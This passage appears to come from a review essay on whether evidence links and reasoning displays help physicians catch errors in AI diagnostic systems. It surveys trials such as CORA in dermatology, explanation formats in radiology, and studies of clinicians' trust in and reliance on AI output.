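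This method can detect effects too small to change the answer, but the figures exclude edits that changed the diagnosis. The findings also came from a separate extraction step, not from a tree that a clinician would see. *CDEG* (2026) similarly tests whether a piece of evidence shifts the preference between two diagnoses before adding it to a graph. It measures this preference in a separate verification step, so evidence could pass without having influenced the original diagnosis.

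Researchers could test the displayed tree directly by changing the patient's record and running the system again. For the woman with breast cancer, they could remove the raised glucose and see whether the diabetes branch disappeared, then remove a result that no branch cites and see whether anything changed. They would have to run the unaltered case several times to learn how much the tree varies by chance. They could also add an incorrect earlier diagnosis to her history and see whether the system adopted it and, if so, whether the tree listed it as a reason.

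## What physicians do when shown supporting evidence

Evidence links make diagnosis safer only if physicians who read them accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. An experiment with a dermatology system called CORA comes close to testing this, because physicians answered each question before and after seeing the system's answer and its sources.

### The CORA experiment

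In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA to answer questions using passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. One language model searches these sources up to three times, stopping when it judges that it has found enough. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, reads the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. It gives no reasoning, so the output lacks the middle level of a reasoning tree.

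The participants were 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and up to five sources, and rated whether each source contained enough information to support the answer.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

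The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to rate the sources without considering whether the answer was correct, and repeated this instruction above every rating. The software highlighted the relevant sentences in each source. It also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so that their reputation would not affect the ratings.

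Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

This large gain does not show that the physicians could tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who copied every answer would have done better than the average participant. The physicians and CORA together therefore failed Fok and Weld's test of complementary performance. If the physicians had adopted every correct suggestion and never abandoned a right answer of their own, their accuracy would have been 94%.

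### When the physician and the system disagreed

Chanda and colleagues use two measures from earlier research on AI advice. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were wrong at first adopted the system's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often physicians who were right at first kept their answer when the system was wrong.

relative AI reliance = 110 right answers adopted / 171 chances to adopt one = 64.3%

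relative self-reliance = 31 right answers kept / 48 chances to lose one = 64.6%

The ideal is 100% on both measures. A physician who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Like the balanced score for verifiability, the two measures show what happens when a system is wrong, even if many of its answers are right.

The next table splits the results by whether the physician had judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

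| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Altogether, they lost 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. The paper does not explain the other six lost answers, which apparently came from cases where CORA had agreed with the physician.

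Deferring to an answer that seemed to have support was reasonable, since CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 disagreements in the middle column. But CORA was also right in 50 (67%) of the 75 disagreements in the last column, where physicians found no support, so apparent support was only a modest clue that its answer was right. Physicians who found no support kept 23 right answers but also 33 wrong ones.

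Wrong answers often looked well supported. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and the published percentages imply that CORA got 24 of these wrong. For 11 of the 24, at least two physicians thought a source supported the wrong answer.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer, and that physicians did not reliably notice the difference. In the terms used for a reasoning tree, such a source is traceable and relevant but not sufficient. The rating question also combined two checks by asking whether a passage contained "enough information" to support the answer. A physician could reasonably have said yes to a passage that accurately described the proposed disease, even if another disease fitted better.

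### Did the sources cause the mistakes?

The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it cannot show how much the sources contributed to the gain in accuracy. Physicians may have changed their minds because of the answer alone, and some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad sources at random. Each physician decided whether a source was supportive after seeing CORA's answer. A physician guessing between two types of rosacea, a skin disease that reddens the face, might be persuaded by CORA's answer first, and therefore read the source generously and rate it as supportive. A physician who was sure of their original answer would probably read the same passage more critically, and would be less likely to switch whatever the source said.

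There was room for such effects, since agreement between physicians about individual sources was only low to moderate.

The figures for resisting wrong answers also come from only 48 decisions, so one decision more or less would move either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for answers that seemed to have support and 79% to 100% for the others. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

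All the physicians also had to rate every source before continuing, which they would not have to do on a busy ward. This could have affected the results in either direction. Physicians who skip the sources might not notice that an answer has no support, and so might not resist it as strongly as the last column of the table shows. But having to look for support may have made some physicians more inclined to find it.

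The setting also differed from a clinic in that the questions came from medical exams and had a fixed set of options. Chanda and colleagues used only the 45.5% of questions in the full collection for which CORA rated the information it had found as sufficient. A system that answered every question would probably have weaker sources for many of its answers.

### An experiment that could settle it

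Chanda and colleagues propose varying the answer and the evidence separately. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each with a source that supports the answer, a source that is only on the same topic, a source that contradicts the answer, or no source.

The patient with hypophosphatasia whom DeepRare misdiagnosed with Sjögren syndrome can illustrate the design. One group of physicians would see the wrong diagnosis with a general description of Sjögren syndrome, a second would see it with a passage explaining that low alkaline phosphatase and deformed bones point to a different disease, and a third would see it with no source. If physicians accepted the diagnosis more often with the general description than with no source, then an irrelevant or insufficient source can cause mistakes. If they accepted it equally often in both cases, the answer itself probably persuaded them.

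The same comparison for right answers would show whether the sources contributed to the improvement in accuracy.

Pairing a wrong answer with a source that truly supports it is difficult, and Chanda and colleagues argue that no such source can exist. That may hold for most exam questions, but an outdated guideline can support an answer that is no longer correct. Letting some physicians skip the ratings would also be useful, because it would show how many open the sources when they don't have to.

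Chanda and colleagues think it is worth testing a system that requires an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Their participants already had to make a similar check, and it did not prevent most of the mistakes when a source seemed supportive. A more specific question might work better, such as which finding in the source rules out the physician's original answer. Chanda and colleagues also suggest marking whether a source establishes the answer or only matches its subject. This would help only if software could make the distinction more reliably than the physicians did.

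### Explanation formats in radiology

The way a system presents its reasoning may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, using a short description and one or two scans per case, and typed in each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. None of the outputs had evidence links.

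One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's first choice. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for correct explanations and the second for incorrect ones.

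| Output | Radiologists | Model's first choice correct | Gain over working alone | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% | 2.5 points | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their conclusion fits the comparison with the list of five but not the one with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation.

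The model was right most often when it reasoned step by step, which complicates the comparison between formats. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats. They point out that this second check removes the cases where the format most affected the advice. Even so, radiologists may have done better largely because they received better advice.

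Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, and of the three formats, that list most resembles a reasoning tree. Length does not obviously explain the result, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list discourages physicians from thinking of diagnoses outside it. They cite research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of possible causes, where people tended to overlook causes that the diagram omitted and a longer list seemed more complete.

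This is a plausible danger for diagnostic trees too, but it cannot explain all of the results. In three of the seven cases where the model's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was lower on the list. Many radiologists probably chose the top entry because the model ranked it first. The pneumonia and tuberculosis tree has no ranking, so it might not have the same effect.

Each format also had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and these were not the same cases in every format. The radiologists gave only one answer per case, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own. CORA's measures avoid this problem because they start from the physician's own answer. As with CORA, the model alone was more accurate than any group of physicians.

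### Adding the reasoning after the diagnosis

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of seeing a list of diagnoses from the effect of seeing the reasoning behind it. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from real admission records. They diagnosed each patient first without help, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning and analysis.

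Yu and colleagues found that the list improved physicians' diagnoses. Adding the reasoning brought no further significant improvement, so physicians seem to have benefited mainly from seeing a disease they had not considered. The gains came from physicians who had recently finished residency and from senior physicians who were not blood specialists. Blood specialists did not improve significantly, partly because they started with better scores.

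Yu and colleagues call the model's output biased when it did not include the correct diagnosis. In those cases, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high as in the other cases. Because the measure combines these two outcomes, it does not show how often physicians gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model's output. Many answers would naturally stay the same, since a list without the correct diagnosis gives a physician little help in finding it. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 5,868.

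The odds were no lower after physicians read the reasoning. If reading it had helped them recognize that the list was wrong and think again, some answers should have improved.

The physicians rated the output as less useful when it had missed the correct diagnosis. However, they gave these ratings after Yu and colleagues had revealed the answer, so the low scores do not show that the physicians noticed the error while making the diagnosis.

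### Trust and error detection

Some researchers measure whether evidence makes clinicians trust a system. Atomic fact-checking breaks an answer into small claims and checks each one separately. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, report a randomized trial of the method in cancer care. Their main result is an increase in trust, not in the number of errors that clinicians found. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) also presents trust as the goal. It describes a urology chatbot that adds references to its answers and lets the reader preview the source text.

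More trust is an improvement only if the trusted answers are correct. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted AI answers more when the answers included citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. A clinician could trust a system more after seeing its fact-checks and still accept just as many of its mistakes.

People who trust an AI answer less do not necessarily act differently. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits both an AI answer and its source papers into individual claims. The interface shows which of the answer's claims have evidence in the papers and which do not. It also shows relevant claims from the papers that the answer leaves out, which ordinary evidence links cannot do.

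The participants were 26 NASA researchers, not physicians. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

| Measure | Sentence links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
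| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the other two differences could easily be due to chance. Reliance is the share of the draft that participants kept, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of word changes to the length of the longer version, so an unedited draft scores 1. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text.

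Over half of the physicians mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and the system's slow responses added to the pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. A physician with several patients waiting would face similar pressures, and a tree that shows every piece of evidence could also be cluttered.

The reliance score is a crude measure because it measures how many words people changed, not whether they fixed an error. Someone could correct the one serious mistake in a draft by changing a single number and still score close to 1. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 people who finished the study, for reasons that included rushing, nonsense text and system delays. The results therefore come from people who were relatively willing to engage with the interface.

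### Does a graph make errors easier to find?

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results for structured explanations in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, although they did not test physicians or medical questions. Each of their 125 participants judged whether ten solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and had to identify the faulty step in any they judged incorrect.

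Some participants saw ordinary text. The others used one of three interactive versions: text divided into steps, lines resembling computer code, or a graph with the numbers in boxes and arrows showing the operations between them.

| Format | Errors detected | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
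| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph was the most effective and fastest format, but the other interactive versions had most of the same advantage over ordinary text. All three interactive versions kept the problem visible beside the solution, summarized the important numbers and gave each quantity its own color. These features may explain more of the improvement than the graph's shape does. A diagnostic tree printed as a block of text would have none of them.

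Colored highlights had the opposite effect in the study by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, where students accepted more wrong answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Those students only had to say whether an answer was right, while Zhou and colleagues asked people to find the faulty step, which encourages them to check every step. Zhou and colleagues also planted an error in 450 of their 500 solutions, whereas a physician using a good diagnostic system would rarely encounter an error and might stop looking.

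Errors in arithmetic are also easier to locate than errors in diagnosis. If a graph shows that 6 × 4 is 28, the reader can see which step is wrong. When a diagnostic graph gives a finding too much weight, as DeepRare did in the hypophosphatasia case, every box and arrow may still be correct.

### How physicians check answers in practice

Interviews suggest that physicians often look beyond the sources a system provides. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany training as general practitioners. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often to suggest possible diagnoses. Their most common way of checking an answer was to compare it with guidelines and other established resources. Some also opened the sources the model cited, asked it follow-up questions, or ignored the answer if they could not resolve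 a contradiction.

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, describe a general practitioner in the Netherlands who had no idea what was wrong with a severely ill 60-year-old woman. A language model suggested a rare disease that affects the whole body. The doctor later looked it up in a guidebook and found that the model was right.

A separate reference has an advantage over a cited passage because the physician chooses where to look. A guideline on the patient's main symptom, for example, may list diseases the system did not consider. But finding a guideline takes longer than clicking a link, and the physician still has to recognize which details matter. The doctors in Germany said that noticing an error depended on what they already knew.

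That makes checking hardest for the people who most need help. Seven of the 17 thought general practitioners were particularly easy to influence because they cover many subjects and often have no colleague nearby to ask. Three said an AI answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had.

Many of the doctors formed their own opinion before consulting the model, as the physicians in the CORA experiment had to do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI system more often if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. A tree that appears as soon as a physician opens the patient's record could therefore lead to more over-reliance than CORA did.

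However, waiting to show the tree until physicians have committed to an answer may reduce the benefit. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them early, but helped very little once they had formed a hypothesis. Late advice can still help, since physicians in the CORA and rare blood disease experiments improved after committing to an answer. Neither experiment compared early with late advice. That comparison is needed to find out whether the extra correct diagnoses from showing a tree early outweigh the extra mistakes.
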